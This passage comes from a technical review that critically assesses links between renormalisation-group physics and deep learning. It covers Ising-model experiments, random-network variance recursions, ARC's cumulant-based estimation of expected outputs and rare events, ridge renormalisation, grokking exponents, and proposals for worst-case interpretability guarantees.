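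Only two parts of the mapping hold up, an identity between two sets of formulas and a correct statement about machines that fit their data perfectly. Neither determines what the hidden units represent. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) identifies the same gap, noting that the argument would prove an equivalence only if its equations fixed the joint distribution of visible and hidden units uniquely. They don't, since the same visible distribution is compatible with both the majority rule and the coin tosses. The review *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) therefore goes too far in presenting the mapping as a rigorous framework for explaining how deep networks learn. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained layers resemble renormalisation steps.

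Lin and Tegmark also prove a theorem that supports the idea that layers discard detail. Suppose the data come from a chain of random steps, such as from "cat" to a pose, then to a lit scene, then to pixels. The best inference from the pixels back to "cat" can then undo the steps one at a time, with each stage keeping only what is informative about the levels above. The theorem describes an ideal classifier, but a trained network with the same outputs may organise its layers differently.

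### Experiments on Ising data

The two-dimensional Ising model is a natural test because physicists know its large-scale behaviour in detail. It has a phase transition at a coupling of about 0.44, where patterns appear at every length scale. Above this value most spins align, and below it the grid is disordered. Mehta and Schwab generated 20,000 grids (40,000 according to their appendix) of 40 × 40 spins at a coupling of 0.408, just on the disordered side. They trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on these grids.

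After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact patch of the grid. The patches were about the same size within a layer and larger in each successive layer, as in Kadanoff's picture of blocks of spins. The network could use the 25 values in its top layer to roughly reconstruct a sample's large-scale pattern.

The architecture didn't encode which spins were neighbours, so the patches are a real finding. But Mehta and Schwab made each layer a quarter the size of the one before, as with blocks of 2 × 2 spins, and penalised large weights strongly enough to prevent each unit from depending on the whole grid. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a network trained to summarise the grid with few connections is likely to group them, whether or not it is renormalising. Mehta and Schwab also didn't measure whether the couplings changed from layer to layer as renormalisation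 predicts.

Later experiments compared neural networks with renormalisation more directly. *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on grids at a range of temperatures, used it to generate a sequence of new grids, and tracked their temperature. The temperature moved towards its value at the phase transition, whereas true renormalisation moves it away from that value, towards complete order from below and complete disorder from above.

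*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* compares one trained layer with one renormalisation step. In block averaging, each coarse-grained spin is the average of four spins in a 2 × 2 square, so it correlates strongly with those four and less with distant ones. The correlations between hidden and visible units in trained machines showed similar patterns, but also differed from renormalisation in important ways.

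*A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group* (2023) calls the original claim controversial but the resemblance in two dimensions compelling. It again found block-like structure in the trained layers, but the weights did not agree numerically with the couplings from a renormalisation calculation. Across these experiments, the resemblance is clearest in pictures of which spins each unit depends on and weaker in comparisons of flows or couplings.

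Koch-Janusz and Ringel instead trained a network to choose block variables that share as much information as possible with spins farther away. Their method could carry out renormalisation steps on the Ising model and estimate one of the numbers that describe its phase transition. This fits Lin and Tegmark's objection, because the researchers supplied the criterion for relevance and it did not come from fitting the data. The result shows that a network can learn to renormalise when trained to do so, but not that deep learning renormalises in general.

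### Extending the correspondence to fully connected networks

The 2014 mapping leaves out the training process and applies only to Boltzmann machines. Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, try to address both limitations with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. The networks take configurations of the spin chain as inputs. Gong and Xia treat the outputs as spins, define a coupling for them, and prove that this coupling tends to zero as training approaches its optimum. Since the chain's coupling also flows to zero, they conclude that training is equivalent to renormalisation.

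This result is much less informative than it sounds, because Gong and Xia assume in their proof that the optimal weights are all zero. With their activation function, such a network outputs 1/2 for every input, so it discards the large-scale features of the chain along with the details.

The limit of zero also depends on how Gong and Xia define the output coupling. In the spin chain, the calculation determines both the new coupling and the constant factor A. Gong and Xia are free to choose how their corresponding factor changes during training, and they choose it so that the coupling ends at zero. If the factor stayed at 1 for a long chain with K = 1 and as many outputs as inputs, the same definition would give a final coupling of about 1.7. The agreement with the fixed point therefore comes from this choice, not from anything the network has learned about the spins.

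Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, extend the approach to continuous data. The probability density of a data point x with N coordinates is proportional to

exp(−θ₁q − θ₂q² − … − θ_R q^R), where q = x₁² + … + x_N²

All the coefficients θ are positive. With only the first term, this is a Gaussian distribution. It belongs to the *exponential family*, a broad class of distributions, but is a special case in which the density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves q unchanged, so the scrambled image would be as probable as the original. Data of this kind have none of the spatial structure that makes coarse-graining useful for images or magnets.

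The theorem states that the corresponding coefficients for the network's last hidden layer converge to the fixed point of the data's coefficients under renormalisation. It assumes that this fixed point exists, that the normalising constants of the data and the layer stay equal, and that certain correlations in the layer's output don't change during training, as the renormalisation equations require. The last assumption presupposes much of the conclusion, because the question is whether training obeys those equations.

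Gong and Xia present the result as explaining why deep networks perform so well on real-world data. But both papers consist of definitions and proofs, and neither contains a testable prediction about the accuracy, errors or internal features of a network trained for an ordinary task. Physicists have had more success using renormalisation for calculations, such as how the statistics of activations change across the layers of very wide networks with random weights.

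## Following the statistics of activations from layer to layer

Before training, a network's weights are random. If the network is wide, the activations in each layer are nearly Gaussian, so a few statistics describe the layer, and a short formula gives the statistics of the next one. Physicists interpret such formulas as a renormalisation flow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses related calculations to estimate the average output of a particular network without running it.

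### The variance recursion

Take a network whose layers all have n ReLU units, and let zⱼ be the value of unit j before the ReLU. Unit i in the next layer computes

zᵢ′ = βᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ReLU(zⱼ)

Suppose the weights Wᵢⱼ and biases βᵢ are drawn independently from Gaussians with mean 0, with variance s/n for the weights and b for the biases. For a fixed input, zᵢ′ is a sum of many small random terms, so its distribution over random draws of the weights is close to Gaussian with mean 0. We only need to calculate its variance, q′.

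The n weighted terms together contribute s times the average of ReLU(z)². If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance q, the ReLU sets it to 0 half the time, so the average of ReLU(z)² is q/2, and

q′ = (s/2) q + b

Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by s/2. For s = 1.8 the factor is 0.9, and 50 layers shrink the variance to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of its original size. For s = 2.2 the factor is 1.1, and 50 layers multiply the variance by about 117. Only s = 2, the standard choice for ReLU networks, preserves the variance.

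Biases can stop the variance from shrinking, but not the differences between inputs. With s = 1.8 and b = 0.1, the variance settles at 1. The biases are the same for every input, so they add nothing to the difference between two inputs. For two similar inputs, the variance of that difference is still multiplied by 0.9 at each layer, so after 50 layers the network responds to both in almost the same way.

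*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) gives the general recursion, which covers other activation functions and the covariance between the network's responses to two inputs. For a ReLU network with s = 2 and no biases, two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with a correlation of 0. The correlation rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three hidden layers, and to about 0.99 after 50. Even with the best choice of s, a random network's responses to different inputs therefore become hard to tell apart when the network is very deep.

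### Depth as a scale

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, develop such recursions into a theory of deep networks modelled on renormalisation. Each step averages over the current layer's random weights and the previous layer's activations, giving a distribution of the same kind for the current layer's activations, with new parameters. Depth corresponds to the length scale in a magnet, an interpretation that Yaida (2019) had proposed in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*.

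In these terms, the departure of s from 2 is relevant, because its effect grows with every layer. The exact shape of the activation function is largely irrelevant. For example, with tanh, the critical weight variance is 1, and the variance of the signal after ℓ layers falls roughly like 1/(2ℓ). With sine, it falls like 1/ℓ. Both variances decay in inverse proportion to depth, so the two functions belong to the same universality class. ReLU belongs to a different class, in which the variance stays constant.

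The analogy with renormalisation is loose. Each step in the spin chain leaves fewer variables, whereas every layer of a network can have the same number of units. The network calculation also averages over random weights rather than fine detail in the data, so the flow describes an ensemble of networks.

### Why depth divided by width controls the error

The recursion is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a layer of n units, the average of ReLU(z)² differs slightly from q/2 by an amount that depends on the weights, so the variance in the next layer varies between networks. Across networks, the values of z in that layer therefore follow a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. This mixture isn't Gaussian, since it produces more very small and very large values than a Gaussian with the same overall variance.

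*Cumulants* measure this departure. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. For a variable with mean 0, the fourth cumulant is the average of z⁴ minus three times the square of the variance. All cumulants above the second are zero for a Gaussian. Hanin proves that in a random network of fixed depth, the odd cumulants are zero, the fourth is of order 1/n, the sixth is of order 1/n², and so on.

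These orders hide a dependence on depth, which is easy to calculate for ReLU networks with s = 2 and no biases. Each layer multiplies q by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n, independently of the other layers. After L hidden layers, the variance of q across networks, relative to the square of its mean, is

(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1

The leading term is 5L/n. For 50 layers of width 1,000, it gives 0.25, and the exact value is 0.28. Both numbers are practically unchanged for 100 layers of width 2,000, because L/n is the same. But for 1,000 layers of width 1,000, the leading term gives 5, and the exact value is about 146. Terms of order 1/nᵏ grow like Lᵏ, so a calculation that keeps only the first correction is accurate only when L/n is small, however wide the network is. Hanin calls L/n the effective depth and shows that it also sets how much gradients fluctuate at the start of training.

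Roberts and colleagues conclude that useful networks have a small but nonzero ratio of depth to width, L/n. If the ratio is close to zero, the network behaves like an infinitely wide one, which is easy to solve but cannot learn new features because its hidden representations do not change during training. If the ratio is large, networks vary so much from one random draw to the next that no simple description exists. For networks between these extremes, the theory keeps the first correction in 1/n and follows it through training. This yields a nearly Gaussian distribution over trained networks, which describes the ensemble rather than any particular network.

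Physicists have also translated these results into quantum field theory. An infinitely wide network corresponds to a field without interactions, and the higher cumulants at finite width correspond to interactions. Erbin, Lahoche and Samary, in *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, interpret a change in the spread of the weights as a renormalisation flow through the space of networks. They also extend the method to networks far from the Gaussian limit and give preliminary numerical results. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) treats finite networks as small departures from the Gaussian case and finds that the cumulants shrink as width grows. None of this work determines what a network with a given set of weights does.

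### Propagating cumulants through one network

ARC's researchers study a single network by holding its weights fixed and letting the inputs vary. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a fully connected network with n inputs, L hidden layers of n units and n outputs. They estimate its average output when the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual method runs many random inputs through the network and averages the outputs. Their algorithm instead starts from the cumulants of the input distribution, up to some maximum order K, and updates them layer by layer.

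For K = 2, it tracks the mean of every unit and the covariance of every pair:

1. At the input, all means are 0, all variances are 1 and all covariances are 0.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At the ReLU, the algorithm treats each unit as Gaussian and computes the mean and variance of its output from a formula. It multiplies the covariance of two different units by the probability that the first is positive and the probability that the second is positive.
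4. It repeats the last two steps for each layer, applies the final weight matrix and returns the means.

The two-bit network from the start of the report, now with Gaussian inputs instead of bits, makes a good test. Its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Before the ReLU, their values have means 0 and −1, each with variance 2. After it, the means are 0.564 and 0.200, so the average output is 0.564 − 2 × 0.200, or about 0.165. The calculation is exact because the values before the first ReLU are Gaussian.

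If another ReLU follows the output, the algorithm has to approximate. It estimates an average of 0.42, but the true value is 0.22. The example is deliberately unfavourable because both hidden units depend on the same sum, so they are perfectly correlated before the ReLU. The covariance rule in step 3 ignores the square and higher powers of the covariance. In a wide random network, the covariance of two units is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so the ignored powers are tiny.

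A larger K adds statistics for groups of three, four or more units. To pass them through the activation function, the algorithm expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to Gaussian variables, and cuts the series short. Wu and colleagues found that the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider unless they made two changes to the obvious version of this method. First, they treated terms in which the same unit appears several times separately and more accurately, because covariances between different units shrink with width but a unit's covariance with itself doesn't. Second, for odd K, they tracked one extra number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1.

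### The theorem and the comparison with sampling

Running one input through a network of width n takes about n² operations, and an average over 1/ε² samples has a squared error of order ε². Sampling therefore takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of the same order with about n/ε² operations, a factor of n fewer.

The theorem assumes that the depth is fixed while the width n grows, that the activation functions are polynomials, and that the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n. The tolerance ε² must be at most of order 1/n² but must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to ReLU, which they used in their main experiments.

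The mean squared error is an average over random weights, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for any particular network. But if the mean squared error is ε², at most 1% of random networks can have an error above 10ε. This limit doesn't apply to a trained network, because its weights aren't drawn at random.

Wu and colleagues computed reference values with about 17 billion samples per network and compared the methods by the number of arithmetic operations. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings and over 100 for some. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error.

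This pattern fits the theory of random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in their tests it grew roughly like Lᴷ for deep networks, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Counting operations also makes the algorithm look somewhat faster than it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post that accompanies the paper, acknowledges that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because its code isn't optimised.

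The advantage was greatest for rare events. In another test, the last activation function was a threshold that output 1 only if its input exceeded 3, so the average output was a small probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. An event with a probability of two in a million almost never occurs in that many samples, and sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error at such probabilities was below 30%.

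### The conjecture that analysis can match sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a trained model would do something catastrophic, even if no test ever triggers it. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an idealised example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

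The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that some such shortcut always does at least as well as sampling. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that takes in the weights and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights and needn't make sense to a human. Given the computing time of 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves in the same time.

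As stated so far, the conjecture is trivially true, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts. There are far too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't formally defined. The main idea is that it may not assume unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose the only available explanation suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 of the n-bit inputs checked. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 outputs and return 100/2ⁿ, unless a better explanation showed why the other inputs should behave the same way.

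ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that a large departure from a reasonable estimate must have a cause that an explanation can identify. If a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%, perhaps only ten of the bits affect its output. An estimator given this fact can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it, since nobody has shown that every such cause has a short explanation.

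So far the successes involve random problems, which have little hidden structure to explain. Besides its work on random networks, ARC has estimated the permanents of random matrices and, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the number of solutions to random logical formulas.

### What goes wrong in trained networks

Parity shows why an algorithm that works on random networks can fail on trained ones. If the bits 0 and 1 are again written as +1 and −1, the parity label of four bits is their product. Multiplying the label by any three of the bits leaves the fourth, because each bit squared is 1. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the fourth bit averages zero, so the label is uncorrelated with the product of any three bits. The label is also uncorrelated with the product of any smaller group, so only a statistic that involves all four bits reveals it.

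Suppose one part of a network computes this label, and a later part multiplies it by the four bits and outputs 1 if the result is +1. The output is always 1. But the five values have the same cumulants up to fourth order as five independent coin tosses, so an estimator that tracks only those cumulants predicts an average output of 1/2. Tracking one fifth-order cumulant would correct the error, but a layer of 256 units has about 8.8 billion groups of five units, each with its own fifth-order cumulant. Ignoring these cumulants does little harm in a wide random network, but training can make any one of them important.

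ARC expects the same problem in practice. It suggests that in a partly trained network, the estimator could use some form of advice about which higher-order cumulants to track, and each training step could update that advice. The simplest trained case ARC has studied is a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It has made partial progress with a different method that takes a polynomial description of the network as advice.

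Other attempts on trained networks have had mixed results:

- Wu and colleagues report that Fischer and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits in 2022 using calculated statistics of each class of images, mostly means and covariances.
- In their own test, they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising the calculated error. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.
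- The talk *Low probability estimation* describes estimates of rare outputs in trained transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to the best methods that didn't.
- On an AlgZoo network with 32 parameters, ARC roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights. It would regard doing the same for the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough.

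Language models are far larger. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems but cannot predict the rate by analysing the model. He thinks good explanations for such behaviour very likely exist, but that there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

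The weights alone may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that studying its code reveals nothing more than running it would, at least to anyone with realistic computing power. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no efficient analysis could recover the structure. ARC proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms, before it can be hidden. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure of this kind.

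## Sorting what matters from what can be ignored in trained networks

Cumulant propagation reduces computation by ignoring statistics that are tiny in wide random networks, but training can make any of them important. Renormalisation handles ignored quantities more carefully, by calculating how removing them changes the description of what remains. Physicists have applied it to very wide trained networks and to a sudden change that some small networks undergo during training. Other researchers hope to use it to prove that the discarded details of a network cannot affect its behaviour.

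### Unlearnable modes act as noise

When the weights of a very wide network are drawn at random, its outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Statisticians call such a distribution over functions a *Gaussian process*. Its *kernel* K(x, x′) is the covariance of the outputs for two inputs x and x′.

The kernel determines a list of functions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, which physicists call *modes*. Each mode has an average square of 1 over the data, and the average product of two different modes is 0. The network's output is a sum of modes, each multiplied by a coefficient. In a random network, the coefficient of mode k has mean 0 and variance λₖ.

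In the simplest theory of training, where the hidden representations stay fixed, λₖ also determines how much of mode k the network learns. If the target function contains mode k with coefficient yₖ and there are n training examples, the trained network's average coefficient is

yₖ × λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/n)

The *ridge parameter* σ² sets how much mismatch with the training data the method tolerates, so a larger value means stronger regularisation. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the network learns 91% of a mode with λ = 0.1, 50% of a mode with λ = 0.01 and 9% of a mode with λ = 0.001. Modes with λ far below σ²/n are effectively unlearnable from that amount of data.

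This formula is exact only when n and σ² are both very large. On a smaller training set, modes that are uncorrelated over all possible data can look correlated, so the unlearnable ones interfere with the rest. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, calculate this interference by removing the modes in thin slices, starting with the smallest λ. Removing modes with a total variance of c changes the ridge parameter to

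σ² + c

On the training examples, the sum of many small modes looks like random noise, so the network in effect fits the remaining modes to noisier data. The procedure stops at the first learnable mode, where λ equals the new ridge parameter divided by n. For example, removing 1,000 modes with λ = 0.001 each raises the ridge parameter from 1 to 2. The network then learns 50% of a mode with λ = 0.02, down from 67%.

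The unlearnable modes therefore regularise the network even if σ² is zero. Jefferson and colleagues use this to explain a *scaling law*, a power law that relates a network's error to the amount of data. Suppose λₖ and yₖ² both fall in proportion to k^−(1+α), a pattern common in real data. With a fixed ridge parameter, the error falls like n^(−α/(1+α)). With σ² = 0, the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to n, and the error falls like n^−α. For α = 1, doubling the data reduces the error by about 29% in the first case and by half in the second. The σ² = 0 argument is heuristic because it applies the formula at the edge of its range, but it gives the same exponent as an earlier exact calculation.

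The simple shift in σ² assumes that mode values behave like independent Gaussian variables over the data. If the size of a removed mode depends on the modes that remain, the extra noise varies from input to input. The paper tests this with a single Gaussian input x and a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1 (up to a constant factor). The target is x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Removing the second mode gives less weight to errors where x² − 1 is large. Under this weighting the target is correlated with x, so the predicted output is no longer zero, and simulations with 100 examples showed this. The effect is small, with a predicted coefficient of at most 0.03 in magnitude for the main settings.

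### Which perturbations grow

This calculation removes modes but doesn't rescale the ones that remain, so it cannot say which quantities are relevant in the physicists' sense of growing under repeated coarse-graining. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, add the rescaling step. They study networks trained with noisy gradient descent on data with power-law modes, where λₖ falls like k^−(1+α) and yₖ² like k^−(1+β). The noise level κ plays the part of the ridge parameter. With n examples, the network can learn modes up to about

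k = (n/κ)^(1/(1+α))

They then add a weak interaction between the modes, proportional to the square of the network's total squared error. This interaction can arise when the network has finite width or when the loss is not exactly the squared error.

In a magnet, each perturbation usually has one exponent that determines how fast it grows or shrinks. A network's modes form a discrete list, and the interaction couples all of them instead of only neighbours, so different effects of the same perturbation grow at different rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore assign each perturbation a range of exponents, called a *scaling interval*. When β = 1 + α, the interval for their interaction runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. For α = 0.2, removing the upper half of the modes multiplies the interaction's strength by between 2.6 and 5.3. Even the lower factor is above 1, so the interaction is relevant.

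A relevant perturbation nevertheless matters less with more data. The procedure removes only unlearnable modes, and more data leaves fewer of them. If there are 10,000 modes and the network can learn the first 100, removing the rest takes between six and seven halvings. If it can learn the first 1,000, it takes between three and four, so the perturbation grows less. Networks that differ in width or loss therefore have increasingly similar learning curves, all approaching that of a Gaussian process, which is the kind of universality the theory predicts.

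The convergence can be very slow. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the main term in the error falls like n^(−1/6) and the largest correction from the interaction falls like n^(−1/3). The correction's share of the error therefore falls like n^(−1/6), so reducing that share tenfold takes a million times as much data.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated noisy training with these exponents for 50 million steps and measured the average error in each mode. The renormalised theory predicted the errors better than calculations that ignored the interaction or included only its first-order effect. The remaining deviations were largest near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes.

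In another test, they cut the number of examples from 1,000 to 500, which increased the errors. They then used the flow equations to choose a new noise level and interaction strength for the smaller training set. With these settings, the errors (scaled by the square root of the number of examples) matched those of the larger system in the modes the two systems shared.

The researchers set the exponents and the interaction strength by hand, so the simulations test the calculation more than whether it applies to ordinary networks. The evidence that learning curves converge is weaker still, because it comes from comparing numerical solutions of the theory with approximate formulas derived from the same theory. Both this theory and the earlier one average over training sets and random networks, so they can predict how the typical error falls with more data, but not which inputs a particular network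 gets wrong.

### Merging neurons during grokking

Some networks fit their training data quickly but only start giving correct answers on new data much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. It resembles a phase transition, which physicists describe with *critical exponents*, the powers that govern how quantities change near the transition point.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate such exponents for networks that add two numbers modulo 97. Each network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and trains on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. In 30 runs with different initial weights and training pairs, every network reached 99% accuracy on the other half between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which the researchers treat as the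 transition point.

Coarse-graining a magnet merges neighbouring spins, but hidden neurons have no positions. Chen and colleagues therefore construct positions from the training loss:

1. They calculate a coupling for each pair of neurons. It is large if the two neurons respond to the same examples and have similar output weights.
2. They place the neurons on a line so that strongly coupled ones are close together. To do this, they give each neuron a number, chosen to minimise the sum of coupling × (difference between the two numbers)² over all pairs. The numbers must average zero and have a fixed overall spread, which rules out giving every neuron the same number.
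3. They merge neighbouring neurons in pairs, which leaves 250 blocks. The coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons.
4. They record the average strength of the couplings between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours, before and after merging.

They repeated this for 13 epochs and five strengths of *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. They then fitted a linear map from the two averages before merging to the two after. Near the transition, the map stretches differences in one direction by a factor of 1.57 and in another by 1.62, so both directions are relevant. The researchers associate the first with changes in weight decay and the second with training time.

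The base-2 logarithms of these factors are 0.652 and 0.692. Standard formulas for a one-dimensional system convert them into five critical exponents. For example, the exponent for the variance of the total squared weight is (2 × 0.652 − 1)/0.692, or about 0.44. The researchers also estimated each exponent directly from the training runs.

| Exponent describes | From merging neurons | Measured directly | Difference |
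|---|---|---|---|
| variance of the training loss between runs | 0.556 | 0.549 | 1.2% |
| change in the total squared weight | 0.503 | 0.545 | 8.3% |
| variance of the total squared weight between runs | 0.438 | 0.480 | 9.7% |
| how the transition sharpens as the modulus grows | 1.444 | 1.400 | 3.1% |
| response to a change in weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 | 7.0% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five predictions come from only two fitted numbers, and those numbers rest on little data. In the fit, the measurement at the transition point has a weight of 1, the neighbouring epochs have a weight of 0.21, and the neighbouring values of weight decay have a weight of 0.05. The central measurement carries about 64% of the total weight, and nearly all the rest comes from its eight closest neighbours. The paper gives no uncertainties for the exponents, which can be very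 sensitive to the fit. If the stretching factor were 1.50 instead of 1.57, the third exponent in the table would fall from 0.44 to 0.25.

There are other reasons for caution. The factor of 1.62 is actually −1.62, so each merging step reverses the direction of a difference, which the researchers attribute to describing the couplings with only two numbers. In a standard phase transition, the variance of the total squared weight would peak at the transition point, but here it peaks at epoch 118. The constructed line is only weakly local, since the closest 2.5% of pairs have couplings just 2.1 times as strong as the most distant 2.5%. The researchers compare this with a random ordering, which shows no decay with distance. A stricter comparison would apply their ordering method to couplings with no hidden structure, because selecting for strong neighbours will tend to produce some even there.

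The best independent support comes from 350 further runs with seven different moduli. When time is rescaled with the exponent from the merging calculation, the accuracy curves for all seven moduli nearly coincide. The best-fitting exponents, 1.50 for one measure and 1.39 for the other, are close to the predicted 1.44. This test assumes that the modulus acts as the system's size, even though the number of neurons stays at 500.

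These exponents describe how a collection of training runs passes through the transition, not any single trained network. Three of the direct estimates use the variation between runs, and the merging calculation requires networks from many epochs and values of weight decay. The exponents can't be used to find which sums a particular network gets wrong, but running that network on all 9,409 pairs would identify every one.

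### The programme of scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme that uses renormalisation to study individual networks. The team includes Jefferson and Maiti from the ridge calculation. They don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. Their programme rests on a distinction between two kinds of coarse-graining.

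*Implicit* coarse-graining is done by the network itself during training or use. A clear example is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Adding noise to an image destroys fine textures before overall shapes, so the noise level acts as a scale. A language model may also represent slowly changing information, such as the topic or the speaker, along with the grammar of the current phrase, even though no part of its training explicitly separates these levels.

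Researchers apply *explicit* coarse-graining to a trained network in order to understand it. For example, they can train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. If the list is made longer, a feature that responds to scientists in general may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Researchers can also discard detail by pruning neurons or by keeping only the directions in which activations vary most.

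Explicit methods are useful to the extent that they match the implicit ones. A tool that cuts off detail at the wrong place may discard something the network uses or introduce distinctions it never learned. In a magnet, distance is the obvious scale. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the size of λₖ, the noise level and the length of the text, and they expect the best scale to combine some of these. They don't count the number of features in a sparse autoencoder or the width of a network as scales in their own right. They leave open the largely empirical problem of finding a suitable scale.

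A complete method would take a set of features, a scale, a cutoff, a behaviour to preserve and a tolerated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of the rest. The team wants to build a toy model in which this works and then a general tool for real networks, but leaves both to future work.

### When a bound on discarded detail is possible

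The bound depends on a property called *separation of scales*. This property holds when, for a fixed coarse description, varying the discarded details changes a chosen behaviour by at most some amount ε.

The spin chain has this property. At a coupling of K = 1, a given spin has an average of 0, and fixing the spin 16 places to its left shifts that average by at most 0.013 in either direction. Fixing the spins further left as well makes no difference, because they affect the given spin only through the one 16 places away. The bound holds for every possible setting of the fixed spins.

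It works because each spin interacts only with its neighbours. The architecture of a fully connected network doesn't provide this locality, and neither does the chain of neurons in the grokking study, where the most distant pairs have couplings about half as strong as the closest ones.

Greenspan and colleagues recognise that separation of scales is a demanding condition. They think a probabilistic version, which limits the influence of discarded details when those details follow their usual distribution, is reasonably achievable, but they would ideally like a strict version that covers all discarded components. They expect to prove separation first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and warn that the guarantees may weaken in realistic systems. The paper therefore specifies what a useful theorem would have to state and leaves proving it as a goal.

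The ridge calculation is the closest existing example. It shows exactly how discarded modes affect the remaining ones, but only on average over data, training sets and networks.

### Inputs chosen to make small details matter

A mode can have little effect on the average error but a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose a mode equals 1,000 on one input in a million and 0 on all others, so that its average square is 1. If its λ is 0.000001, its coefficient in a random network is typically about 0.001, which changes the output on those rare inputs by about 1. Training on 100 examples with σ² = 1 hardly alters the coefficient, because λ is far below the threshold of 0.01. In the ridge calculation, removing this mode adds only a millionth to σ². That is correct for the average error, but someone who searches for the rare inputs can find a network whose output on them is off by 1.

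Many small details can also add up to a large effect. Suppose a tool discards 1,000 directions in a network's activation because the value along each is always +0.01 or −0.01, and a later layer adds up all 1,000 values. If the signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, and even a million random tests are unlikely to produce a total above 1.7. But an input that makes every sign positive produces a total of 10, although each value stays within its normal range.

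A bound for all inputs must therefore allow for a change of 10, unless we can prove that no permitted input aligns the signs. In this example, the probabilistic version of separation of scales can hold while a strict version with a small ε fails. One check that Greenspan and colleagues suggest is to perturb the discarded directions and measure how much the behaviour changes. This check has the same problem, because random perturbations would make these directions look harmless. Searching for the worst perturbation would be more informative, but failing to find a harmful one doesn't prove that none exists.

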